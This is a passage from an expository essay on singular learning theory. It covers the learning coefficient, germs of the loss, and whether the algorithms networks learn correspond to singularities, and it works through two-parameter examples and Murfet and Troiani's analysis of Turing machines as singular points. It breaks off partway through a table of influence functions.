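# What it means for learned algorithms to correspond to singularities of the loss

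## Background: loss, flat directions and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics about models in which many different settings of the adjustable numbers give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the early 2000s, drawing heavily on algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes formed by solutions of equations. According to his main theorems, the shape of a model's error around its best settings controls how the model learns from data, at least when the learning is Bayesian. Some researchers have since argued for the stronger claim that the algorithm a trained network has learned corresponds to that shape. This claim relies on a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with two-dimensional examples and checked by hand.

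### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A single network can have up to trillions of them (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Write w for the list of parameters and d for its length. For each input x, the network assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to every possible output y. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the data, and is the average of −log p over the correct outputs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes w in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all d parameters, with each possible network as a point on a map and its loss as the height of the ground there.

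Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n training examples, and L(w) is the average loss over the distribution they are drawn from. The theory studies the geometry of L. The excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus the lowest value L can reach, so it is zero exactly where the model is optimal and positive everywhere else. When some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly (the "realisable" case), K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

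Gradient descent ends with one w. A Bayesian learner ends with a probability distribution over all of them, the posterior. The learner starts from a prior φ(w), multiplies it by the probability that w gives to the observed outputs, and rescales:

posterior(w) = φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)) / Zₙ

Here Zₙ is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. A region of parameter space can have high posterior weight because its best parameters fit very well, or because it contains many parameters that fit nearly as well. Singular learning theory is mostly about how to measure the volume of these nearly optimal parameters.

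### One function, many parameters

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If a neuron uses the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), we can also multiply its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. A typical parameter setting therefore lies on a curve of equivalent settings. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied the Fisher information, the matrix that gives how fast a model's predictions change as its parameters move in each direction. They found that for feedforward ReLU networks this matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, which means the predictions have zero rate of change in at least one direction.

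Symmetries like these come with the architecture and are present almost everywhere in parameter space, so they do little to distinguish one solution from another. Other freedoms exist only in particular places. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which makes the later layer ignore one neuron, so that neuron's incoming weights can take any value. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the architectural symmetries are the boring part. He is interested in how different solutions have different freedoms, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

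In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for computing the outputs from the inputs, and many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, one program can stop at the first A it finds, while another can count every A and check whether the total is above zero. A model's mechanism is the way it computes its input-output function.

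K compares outputs only on inputs that the data distribution contains, so two networks can both have K(w) = 0 and disagree on all other inputs. Levine describes a video game agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, which looked the same as going to the coin until someone moved the coin. Evidence about networks that agree on every possible input may therefore not apply to networks that agree only on the data distribution, and vice versa.

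### Flat directions, singular points and germs

For example, the graph of K = x² + y², which has two parameters, is a round bowl. Its single optimal point is at the bottom, and moving away from that point in any direction increases K.

K = (u + v)² depends only on the sum u + v, so raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 leaves K unchanged. The optimal parameters form the line v = −u. A model that predicts (u + v)·x when the right answer is always zero has an excess loss of this form.

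One of the smallest two-layer networks multiplies its input by a and then by b. When the correct output is again always zero, this network gives K = a²b², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The optimal parameters therefore form two lines that cross at the origin.

Degeneracy means that the parameters can move in some directions while the loss stays flat, either exactly or to some order. The loss is exactly flat along the line v = −u. The one-parameter function K = w⁴ is flat only to some order. Its minimum at zero is isolated, but K grows so slowly nearby that its second derivative at zero vanishes.

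A singular point is a degenerate point where the set of optimal parameters has no well-defined smooth tangent space, such as a crossing or a cusp. The origin of the cross is singular. The line v = −u has no singular points, although every point on it is degenerate. Researchers also use the word more loosely. Statisticians in Watanabe's tradition call a whole model singular if it is not regular, that is, if different parameters can give the same predictions or the Fisher information has a null direction. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) uses "singularity" for the behaviour of the loss near any exact solution in its setting, even where the loss is bowl-shaped.

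The germ of a function at a point describes its behaviour arbitrarily close to that point. Two functions have the same germ there if they agree on some neighbourhood of the point, however small. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near the point, so its germ amounts to the full list of Taylor coefficients there. The learning coefficient reduces this potentially infinite amount of information to one number.

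### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and for analytic K it always does so in the same form:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number that algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, and c is a constant. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so good parameters are plentiful. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain that when m = 1, halving an already small error tolerance requires specifying the parameters with λ more bits of precision.

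In both examples, the two parameters range from −1 to 1. For the bowl K = x² + y², the points with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For K = (u + v)², the points with K ≤ ε form a strip around the diagonal, where |u + v| ≤ √ε. The strip's area is 4√ε − ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2.

Both models have two parameters, but in one of them, changes in u and v that cancel leave the loss unchanged, so only one of the two directions affects it. In the coordinates s = u + v and t = u − v, that model's excess loss is s².

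| K | Optimal set | Area where K ≤ ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | one point | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| (u + v)² | a line | 4√ε − ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| a²b² | two crossing lines | 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |

λ and m can also be found from the integral ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z dw, extended to negative z, and the proofs use this method. The largest pole of ζ is at z = −λ and has order m. For (u + v)², the integral reduces, apart from factors that do not affect the pole, to ∫ |s|^(2z) ds between −1 and 1. This equals 2/(2z + 1), which has a pole at z = −1/2. For a²b², the integral is a product of two such factors, so the pole at −1/2 is double and m = 2.

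In a regular model, K looks like a sum of d squares near its one optimum, so the near-optimal set is an ellipsoid with every radius proportional to √ε, and λ = d/2. In singular models, λ ≤ d/2, provided the model can represent the true distribution. Murfet and colleagues work out the case in which K is locally a sum of d′ squares, with d′ smaller than d, and find that λ = d′/2, half the number of directions in which K varies. For example, a model with ten parameters and eight squares has λ = 4, while a regular model with ten parameters has λ = 5.

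The quantity 2λ, which some people read as the effective number of parameters, need not be a whole number. Lau and colleagues give the example K = w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is 1/4 and 2λ is therefore 1/2.

λ is also not an absolute measure of simplicity. Lau and colleagues built a deliberately contrived model with a single parameter between 0 and 1, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = 1/2, while the random table has λ = 1/16 because the eighth power makes the loss landscape extremely flat near w = 0. So if λ has anything to do with the algorithm inside a neural network, the connection must come from the particular way networks turn parameters into computation, not from the volume law alone.

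If two non-negative functions f and g are comparable near a point, they have the same λ and m there, which saves a great deal of calculation. Comparable means that c·g ≤ f ≤ C·g near the point for some positive constants c and C. These inequalities imply that the volume where f ≤ ε lies between the volumes where g ≤ ε/C and where g ≤ ε/c. Multiplying ε by a constant changes neither the exponent nor the power of the logarithm, which determine λ and m.

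Murfet and Troiani rely on this to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which contains logarithms, with a polynomial. However, it also means that λ can't be used to distinguish functions that stay within a constant factor of each other. For example, the bowls x² + y² and x² + 100y² have the same λ, although the second is ten times narrower in the y direction.

### The local coefficient and the free energy

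A trained network sits at one point, so the useful quantity is usually local. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, of a solution w₀ is the exponent in the volume law when V(ε) counts only parameters in a small ball around w₀. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC over all optimal points. On the cross a²b² = 0, the LLC is 1/2 at every point. The origin, where the lines cross, differs from the other points only in m, which is 2 there and 1 elsewhere.

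Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore does not change the LLC, but it can change measures of flatness based on second derivatives.

The LLC matters to a Bayesian because of the free energy. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, leaving out the common factor Zₙ, so a lower free energy means more weight. For a small region around w₀, Watanabe's theorem takes the form

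F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

We can derive the formula with a rough argument. With n examples, the factor exp(−nK) is negligible unless K is about 1/n or less. The weight of the region is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times V(1/n), the volume of parameters with K at most 1/n. By the volume law, V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of the weight gives the formula.

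When the best parameters in two regions make the same predictions, their loss terms are equal on every dataset and cancel. As data accumulate, the region with the lower λ gains weight relative to the other by a factor proportional to n raised to the difference between the two coefficients. If one region has the local shape of the bowl (λ = 1) and the other that of the line (λ = 1/2), this factor is √n up to a constant, or about a thousand at a million examples. If the two values of λ are equal, the region with the larger m gains weight, but only by a power of log n. A Bayesian learner's average prediction error on new data also depends on λ and is approximately λ/n.

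When two solutions differ in loss, the one with the higher loss can still have more weight if its LLC is lower. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 per example lower than solution B's, but its LLC is 5 higher. Ignoring the bounded terms, B has most of the weight up to about 55,000 examples, and A has most of it beyond that. Murfet and Troiani warn that the smaller terms in the formula may also play a significant role in practice, and call λ a starting point for the theory.

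The theorem also assumes an analytic K and a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. This bound holds when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues think it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The theorem is about the posterior, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on alignment and training data, acknowledges that the parameters gradient descent finds are not necessarily the ones the posterior makes most probable.

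Nobody can work out λ by hand for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the trained parameters w₀ and take gradient steps on small batches of data, adding random noise at each step and a pull back towards w₀, so that the parameters wander around the solution instead of leaving it. The walk samples approximately from a flattened version of the posterior, in which the loss term carries an extra factor β = 1/log n. The estimate is

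λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w₀).

If the volume of good parameters grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss under this flattened posterior is λ/(nβ), so the formula returns λ. Informally, small random changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little at a very degenerate point. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose true coefficients Miki Aoyagi had derived. The estimates matched the theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters. ResNet image classifiers have no true values to check against, so Lau and colleagues compare estimates between closely related networks and do not trust the absolute numbers. Researchers still dispute how much the estimator captures in realistic networks.

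### From Watanabe's remark to a claim about algorithms

The word "corresponds" goes back to Watanabe. In the preface to *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, Watanabe (2009) listed neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models among the models that are singular, and wrote that in them "knowledge to be discovered from examples corresponds to a singularity". He gave this as the reason a mathematical account of learning in such models had been so hard to develop. In that setting, the remark is most naturally about where the true distribution lies in parameter space, not about algorithms. The knowledge to be discovered is the distribution behind the examples, and the parameters that reproduce it can form a set with crossings and cusps, where classical statistics breaks down.

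For years few people outside Watanabe's circle in Japan studied the theory. Murfet, Wei and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper to invite others to apply it to deep learning. The theory reached AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, from about 2022. Murfet told Filan that when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked him what the theory could offer alignment, he first answered that it was not useful. By mid-2023 he had changed his mind and sketched an analogy with developmental biology. He suggested that if learning passes through stages, changes in local geometry might reveal when structure forms inside a network. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others turned the sketch into a research programme called developmental interpretability. A series of essays, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, explained the mathematics to alignment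 researchers by picturing flat valleys instead of parabolic basins. It also noted that engineers do not train networks in the theory's Bayesian setting.

The claim grew over time. A talk for a safety audience, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presented the theory as a framework in which data shape a network's internal structure and geometric analysis may make that structure readable. Murfet and Troiani go further and construct what they call a correspondence between the structure of Turing machines and the structure of singularities, in which two programs that compute the same function can have different local geometry. "Corresponds" could mean that two things are identical, that one determines the other, or that one is a rough guide to the other. Watanabe's remark attached a singularity to a true distribution, which many algorithms can reproduce, whereas Murfet and Troiani attach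 one to each program.

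## What the claim could mean, and what would refute each reading

For a fixed architecture, data distribution and prior, each solution (a parameter setting where the excess loss K is zero) has two labels. One is the germ of K at that solution, meaning the behaviour of K arbitrarily close to it. The other is the algorithm the network runs with those parameters, which most writers on the subject call its internal structure. The claim that algorithms correspond to singularities is about how closely these two labels are related.

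### Identity, supervenience and heuristic

On the strongest reading, the correspondence is identity, meaning that two solutions have the same structure exactly when they have the same germ. A complete dictionary would then translate algorithms into germs and back.

Identity combines two one-way claims, either of which could be true without the other. Philosophers say that A supervenes on B when A cannot differ unless B does. For example, a pupil's exam total supervenes on the marks for the separate questions, because the same marks always give the same total, though many different sets of marks can add up to it. If structure supervenes on geometry, equal germs imply equal structures, although one algorithm may occur with many different germs. The other claim is that geometry supervenes on structure, which means that equal structures imply equal germs, although different algorithms may share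 a germ.

The two directions serve different purposes. To find out what a network is doing by measuring its loss landscape, we need structure to supervene on geometry. Otherwise, several algorithms could share the same germ. To predict which of two candidate algorithms the Bayesian posterior will favour, we need geometry to supervene on structure. Otherwise, two copies of the same algorithm could have different values of λ, the learning coefficient.

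On the heuristic reading, which is much looser, geometry is evidence about structure in roughly the way that a fever is evidence of an infection.

| Reading | Claim | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Structures are equal exactly when germs are equal | Two solutions that share a germ but not a structure, or a structure but not a germ |
| Structure supervenes on geometry | Equal germs imply equal structures | Two solutions with equal germs and different structures |
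| Geometry supervenes on structure | Equal structures imply equal germs | Two solutions with equal structures and different germs |
| Heuristic | Geometry is evidence about structure, with exceptions and no general law | Across many networks, geometric measurements predict structure no better than simpler measurements do |

A single pair of solutions can refute identity or either kind of supervenience, but not the heuristic reading, which allows exceptions. To test that reading, researchers have to choose a set of networks, a geometric measurement and a baseline in advance, and then check whether the measurement beats the baseline. The baseline is important because loss, geometry and internal circuits all change during training, so almost any two of them will be correlated over time.

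If two solutions of the same model have different learning coefficients λ, their germs are different, so a pair with the same structure and different λ would refute the claim that geometry supervenes on structure. But solutions with the same λ can still have different germs, so a pair with equal λ and different structures would refute only the much stronger claim that λ alone determines the structure.

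Experiments also cannot reach the limit that defines a germ. The function K = w⁴ + 10⁻⁸w² has the germ of a bowl, with λ = 1/2. Yet at small tolerances ε well above 10⁻¹⁶, the volume of good parameters shrinks as ε^(1/4), as it would for w⁴ alone. The sceptical essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the related objection that the theory is exact only once there are enough data, and that the errors before that point could be very large in high-dimensional networks. So a researcher who measures two different coefficients has found a difference at one scale, and needs a further argument to show that the germs differ.

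### When two germs count as the same

All of these tests depend on what "equal germs" means. For example, the two-layer network with K = a²b² multiplies its input by a and then by b. At the solution (a, b) = (1, 0), the first layer passes the input on unchanged and the second multiplies it by zero. At the solution (0, 1), the first layer multiplies the input by zero and the second passes the result on unchanged. The loss is flat in the a direction and curves upwards in the b direction near (1, 0), and the directions are swapped near (0, 1).

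Whether these germs differ depends on the rule for comparing them. If we keep the names of the coordinates, the germs are different, and the difference shows which layer blocks the input. If we may swap a and b, the germs are identical, and anyone who thinks the two networks have different mechanisms must conclude that structure does not supervene on geometry.

Any comparison of germs has to allow some changes of coordinates. Swapping two neurons in the same layer permutes the parameters, and so reorders the Taylor coefficients of K, but we wouldn't call the result a new algorithm. The same is true of rescaling a ReLU neuron, which stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. If we compared Taylor coefficients literally, each of these changes would give the same structure a different germ, and geometry would fail to supervene on structure merely because of how the parameters are ordered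 or scaled.

Allowing every smooth invertible change of coordinates creates the opposite problem. By the Morse lemma, a function with a bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions becomes a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates. Any two bowl-shaped solutions of the same model therefore have the same germ, whatever algorithms they run. Raoul Bott's extension of the lemma covers solutions that form a smooth curve or surface, provided that K has positive curvature in the remaining d′ directions. K then becomes a sum of d′ squares, and the only information left in the germ is the number d′. Two such solutions with the same d′ but different algorithms would refute the claim that structure supervenes on geometry in this sense. The germ can carry more information only at more degenerate points, such as crossings, cusps and quartic minima.

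Other rules for comparing germs give different results from one another. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on networks that suddenly generalise long after fitting their training data, gives an example of two losses that vanish at the same parameters but have different local learning coefficients. Comparability (agreement up to a constant factor) is stricter than having the same zero set, but comparable germs can still differ in shape. The table applies four rules to some simple pairs near the origin.

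| Pair of losses | Same zero set | Same after a smooth coordinate change | Comparable | Same λ and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² and x² + 100y² | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x⁴ + y⁴ and (x² + y²)² | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (x + y)² and (x − y)² | no | yes | no | yes |
| x⁴ + y⁴ and (x + y)² | no | no | no | yes |
| w² and w⁴ | yes | no | no | no |

In the fourth row, one loss has a single optimal point and the other has a line of them, yet λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for both. Murfet and Troiani avoid part of the difficulty because each of their coordinates belongs to a particular entry in a program's code and so has its own meaning. The weights of a neural network are labelled too, but many of the labels are interchangeable.

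### The same functions with a different learning coefficient

Changing the parametrisation can change λ even when the model contains the same functions. Suppose a model has one parameter w between −1 and 1 and predicts w·x, and the right answer is always zero. Then K = w², up to a constant factor. The parameters with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.

We can write w = v³ and treat v as the parameter. As v runs from −1 to 1, v³ takes every value between −1 and 1 exactly once, so the new model contains the same functions as the old one, and each function still comes from exactly one parameter value. But K is now v⁶. The parameters with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/6), so λ = 1/6. When ε is one in a million, 10% of the possible values of v satisfy K ≤ ε, compared with 0.1% of the possible values of w.

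This is consistent with the theorem that smooth invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, because the proof by Lau and colleagues requires the inverse to be smooth too. The change of coordinates then stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. For w = v³ the factor is 3v², which is zero at the solution, v = 0. The substitution w = v + v³ meets the requirement because its factor, 1 + 3v², is never less than 1. It gives K = v² + 2v⁴ + v⁶, whose first term dominates near zero, so λ is still 1/2.

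Cubing changes λ because it changes how much of the parameter space each group of functions occupies. A uniform prior over v assigns far more probability to functions close to zero than a uniform prior over w does. Murfet and Troiani define the learning coefficient for a loss and a prior together, so we can undo the change by converting the prior too. A uniform prior over w becomes a prior proportional to v² in terms of v. For a loss v^(2k) and a prior proportional to |v|^h, the general formula that Lau and colleagues give reduces to λ = (h + 1)/(2k). With k = 3, a uniform prior over v (h = 0) gives 1/6, while the converted prior (h = 2) gives 3/6, the original 1/2.

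Whether this is a counterexample to the claim that geometry supervenes on structure depends on what counts as the same algorithm. Both models multiply the input by a number. If that is the whole algorithm, they have the same structure but different germs, and the claim is false as a statement about all models. However, v³·x is also the output of a three-layer network in which every layer multiplies by the same weight v. Someone who counts three multiplications as a different algorithm from one would expect the germs to differ.

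A defender can avoid this dispute by comparing solutions only within a single parametrised model, but we then can't use λ to judge whether an algorithm in one architecture is simpler than one in another. Lau and colleagues accept this in principle, but think λ may depend less on the model in neural networks, where parameters seem to them closer to "source code" than to "tuning constants". They leave that question to future research.

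The data distribution has to stay fixed as well. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is always zero, and the two inputs vary independently. Then K = w₁² + w₂², up to constant factors, and λ = 1. If x₂ is zero in all the data, K = w₁² and λ = 1/2. So the same network, at w = (0, 0), has a different germ under each distribution.

The case where x₂ is always zero also creates a problem in the other direction. Compare the solutions (0, 0) and (0, 5). K equals w₁² near both, so all their Taylor coefficients agree. Yet one network ignores x₂ and the other multiplies it by five. If structure includes what a network would do with inputs outside the data, it does not supervene on the geometry of the loss, even under the strictest rule for comparing germs. Defenders can restrict "structure" to what the network does on the data, or measure the geometry under several data distributions.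 But the restriction excludes Levine's reason for wanting to know which algorithm a network has learned, which is that the algorithm determines what the network does on inputs unlike its training data.

### Structure has no agreed definition

Unlike a germ, internal structure has no agreed formal definition. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge this for computer programs, and conclude that the evidence must consist of examples in which a recognisable feature of a program appears in the geometry. They also discuss whether everything in the geometry has a computational meaning. Formally, they can answer yes, because they can interpret every Taylor coefficient of the polynomial they study. But they suspect this answer is too strong, and say nobody can settle the question without deciding what counts as computational structure.

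Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that they use "structure" loosely, and they borrow a dictionary definition about the arrangement of parts in something complex. They consider the right conception of internal structure in neural networks an open question that interpretability research must address before it can succeed deeply.

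How we define structure can settle the question before anyone runs an experiment. If structure means the complete list of parameters, geometry supervenes on it trivially, because the same parameters always have the same germ. If structure means only the input-output function, geometry does not supervene on it. For example, the network with K = a²b² outputs zero both at (1, 0) and at the origin, but the lines of optimal parameters cross only at the origin. If structure means the germ itself, identity is true by definition, and we learn nothing about networks from it. A useful definition has to be coarser than the list of parameters and finer than the function, and it can't be derived from the geometry.

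Modular addition, a common test task, shows why this matters. The network has to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. According to Levine, small transformers (the architecture behind language models) learn to do this with a "clock" algorithm. Roughly, they represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles. The frequency is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the number runs from 0 to p − 1, and different training runs end up with different frequencies.

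Suppose that all pairs of numbers are equally likely. If we relabel the numbers by multiplying them all by the same factor modulo p, the task stays the same, but a network with one set of frequencies becomes a network with another. The relabelling only permutes the parameters, so the two networks have the same germ up to a permutation of coordinates. This is a counterexample to structure supervening on geometry if frequencies are part of the algorithm, but not if they are a detail of how the network carries it out. It seems more natural to treat them as a detail, but that is a judgement about algorithms that calculating λ cannot settle.

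### Who defends which reading

Proponents of the theory have defended different readings, sometimes in the same talk. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland compared the hoped-for result to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise match between logical proofs and computer programs. "In the most ambitious case", programs would correspond to critical points of the loss, the parts of a program to the parts of a singularity, and the steps of writing a program to phase transitions during training. Researchers could then extract almost everything they care about from the geometry. This is the identity reading, which Hoogland presented as an ambition. Some proponents have also written that they expect understanding the geometry of the loss landscape to be equivalent to understanding internal structure, how it generalises and how to control which structures arise. This is also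 an identity reading, although it concerns the whole landscape rather than only the germ at one solution.

Murfet and Troiani more cautiously offer a "hypothesis" that the geometry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence encodes the internal computational structure of Turing machines, and potentially of other singular models such as neural networks, and that this structure may be discoverable from data. They call the accompanying philosophy structural Bayesianism. If geometry encodes structure completely, then structure supervenes on geometry. They don't claim that the relationship is unique, and they say that a program's geometry depends on how one chooses to encode and run it. They describe their construction as a structure-preserving map from programs to singularities, but such a map can still send two different programs to the same singularity.

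Structural Bayesianism also contains a weaker claim, that the posterior can prefer some algorithms to others that make the same predictions. A single example would establish this, and the network with K = a²b² almost provides one, since the origin and the point (1, 0) give the same outputs but have different multiplicities. Refuting the claim would require showing that solutions with the same outputs always have equally favourable geometry. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland used the name for a stronger hypothesis, that the geometry reflects the algorithms a model has learned. The hope is to work out the algorithm from the geometry, which requires that no two different structures have the same germ.

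Wang and colleagues proposed a wider correspondence, which others now call S4, between four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the stages of learning, and the organisation of computation in the trained model. They placed it in a tradition that includes the Curry–Howard correspondence, but claimed only to have begun to establish it for one kind of small language model.

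Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the heuristic reading. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. For each head, they froze all the other weights and estimated the LLC repeatedly throughout training. A clustering algorithm then grouped the resulting curves by shape. The clusters matched the types of head that the researchers had separately identified from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. However, the researchers needed the whole training history to sort the heads confidently. Two induction heads with different roles also finished with nearly identical LLCs. One was more specialised in the kinds of pattern found in computer code, and the LLCs separated only when the researchers measured them on code.

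*You Are What You Eat* turns S4 into a one-way chain, in which structure in the data shapes the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training shapes the structure inside the model. This causal claim doesn't fit neatly under either kind of supervenience. It is about the whole landscape and the path that training takes across it, so it could be true even if the germ at the end of the path told us little about the algorithm. The landscape also doesn't determine the outcome by itself, since training runs on the same modular addition task end up with different frequencies. To refute the chain, one would have to change the data in ways that alter the landscape and find no systematic effect on the structures that networks learn. The paper also acknowledges that the connection between internal structure and generalisation still needs mathematical clarification.

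Most people use the heuristic reading in practice. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) lists half a dozen experimental papers that have corroborated the "utility" of the geometric view for networks trained in the ordinary way. A measurement can be useful without determining the algorithm. Daniel Murfet took a similar position in his interview with Filan. He described the mathematical theory as very solid and its match with Bayesian phase transitions in toy models as quite solid, but said that what happens in very large systems was a deep and difficult question. When the estimated LLC of a language model changes during training, he takes that as a sign that its internal structure is changing, though he thinks the values themselves are most likely wrong.

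## Theorems about programs: Turing machines as singular points

Murfet and Troiani study the loss around computer programs because a program's algorithm is explicit, while the algorithm inside a trained network can't simply be looked up. But programs are discrete. Changing one instruction gives a different program, with nothing in between, so we need to place programs in a continuous space before there is a loss landscape to study.

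Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) had already worked in such a space in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. They wrote that the zero-loss parameters form an extended set with a complicated shape, and that picturing the correct programs as isolated low points of the loss is a false intuition carried over from regular models. Murfet and Troiani go further and relate the shape around each program to how the program runs.

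### From a program to a smooth loss

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table with one line for each combination of a symbol and a state. Each line gives the symbol to write, the new state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

A universal machine can run any such program by simulating it. In Murfet and Troiani's version, the program's table is stored on a "description tape". To simulate one step, the universal machine scans the table from top to bottom and compares each line with the current symbol and state. When a line matches, the machine copies its instructions, overwriting those from any earlier match. It carries out the remaining instructions at the end of the scan. After a fixed number of simulated steps it stops, and the final state,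 accept or reject, is the program's answer.

The continuous space comes from letting the universal machine misread the table. A noisy code replaces each entry with a probability distribution. For example, the new state in some line might be "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. An ordinary program is a noisy code in which every probability is 0 or 1. Near a given program, the coordinates w₁, w₂, … are the probabilities of reading each wrong value of each entry, so the program is at w = 0. With s symbols and q states, there are s·q·(s + q) coordinates.

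The universal machine draws a fresh sample every time it needs an entry. If it needs the result of an earlier step twice, it computes that result twice, with new samples each time. A computation path is one route by which a single reading of an entry can affect the final answer, and a typical entry has several. Murfet and Troiani derive this rule by writing the universal machine in linear logic, a system that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption. There, differentiating a program means replacing one copy of an input and leaving the others unchanged. They say readers can skip the logic and take the rule as given.

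Let P(x, w) be the probability that the noisy code w gives the wrong answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani study the function

H(w) = average over x of P(x, w)²

which is a polynomial, because P is one. It stands in for the excess loss K. A program that never errs gives wrong answers probability zero, where the logarithm in K is infinite, so they mix a tiny fixed chance of a coin-flip answer into both the model and the truth. K and H are then comparable near every correct program, so they have the same λ and m, and their second derivatives vanish in the same directions. Their Taylor coefficients are not the same, though, and the exact results below are about H.

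### Error syndromes and influence functions

An error syndrome records, for every computation path, whether the reading at its start goes wrong and in what way. The name comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. The weight of a syndrome counts its errors of each type.

The influence function gᵢ(x) is the rate at which P(x, w) grows as wᵢ increases from zero. When wᵢ is tiny, two errors in the same run are far less likely than one, so only syndromes with a single error affect this rate. Each path on which a single error of type i makes the program answer x wrongly adds wᵢ to P, so gᵢ(x) is the number of such paths.

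The second derivatives of H follow from the product rule:

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)]

where E is the average over inputs. The product rule also produces a term containing P itself, but P is zero at a correct program. The matrix of these second derivatives is called the Hessian. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which H curves, equals the number of linearly independent influence functions. If the rank is full, then every entry of the program affects the answers in its own way, and no combination of other entries reproduces its effect.

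Higher derivatives work similarly. To differentiate H with respect to a collection of coordinates, we split the collection into two non-empty groups in every possible way and add up the averages E[g·g′] with whole-number weights, where g and g′ are the influence functions of the two groups. The influence function of a group is a weighted sum of counts of syndromes whose errors all lie in the group. So every Taylor coefficient of H depends on which combinations of misreadings change the program's answers, and for which inputs.

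### A program that looks for an A

Murfet and Troiani analyze a program, detectA⁽⁰⁾, that accepts a string of As and Bs if the string contains an A. The program starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first symbol. It moves right past Bs, and when it reaches an A it switches to "accept" and stays in that state. The table also shows a second program for the same task, which *Geometry of Program Synthesis* found by random search.

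| Symbol read | State | detectA⁽⁰⁾: write, new state, move | detectA⁽¹⁾: write, new state, move |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank | accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B | reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
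| B | accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

There are three symbols and two states, so there are 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 coordinates. The inputs are A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely, and the program runs for two steps.

For detectA⁽⁰⁾, 24 of the 30 possible errors never change an answer on their own. Some are in lines that the program doesn't reach. Others alter a symbol that the head is about to leave behind, or a move that comes too late to matter. The other six errors have these influence functions:

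| Error probability | Line | Misreading | A, AB, AA | B | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | A, accept | new state reject | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ | blank, reject | new state accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₃ | A, reject | new state reject | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w₄ | B, reject | new state accept | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
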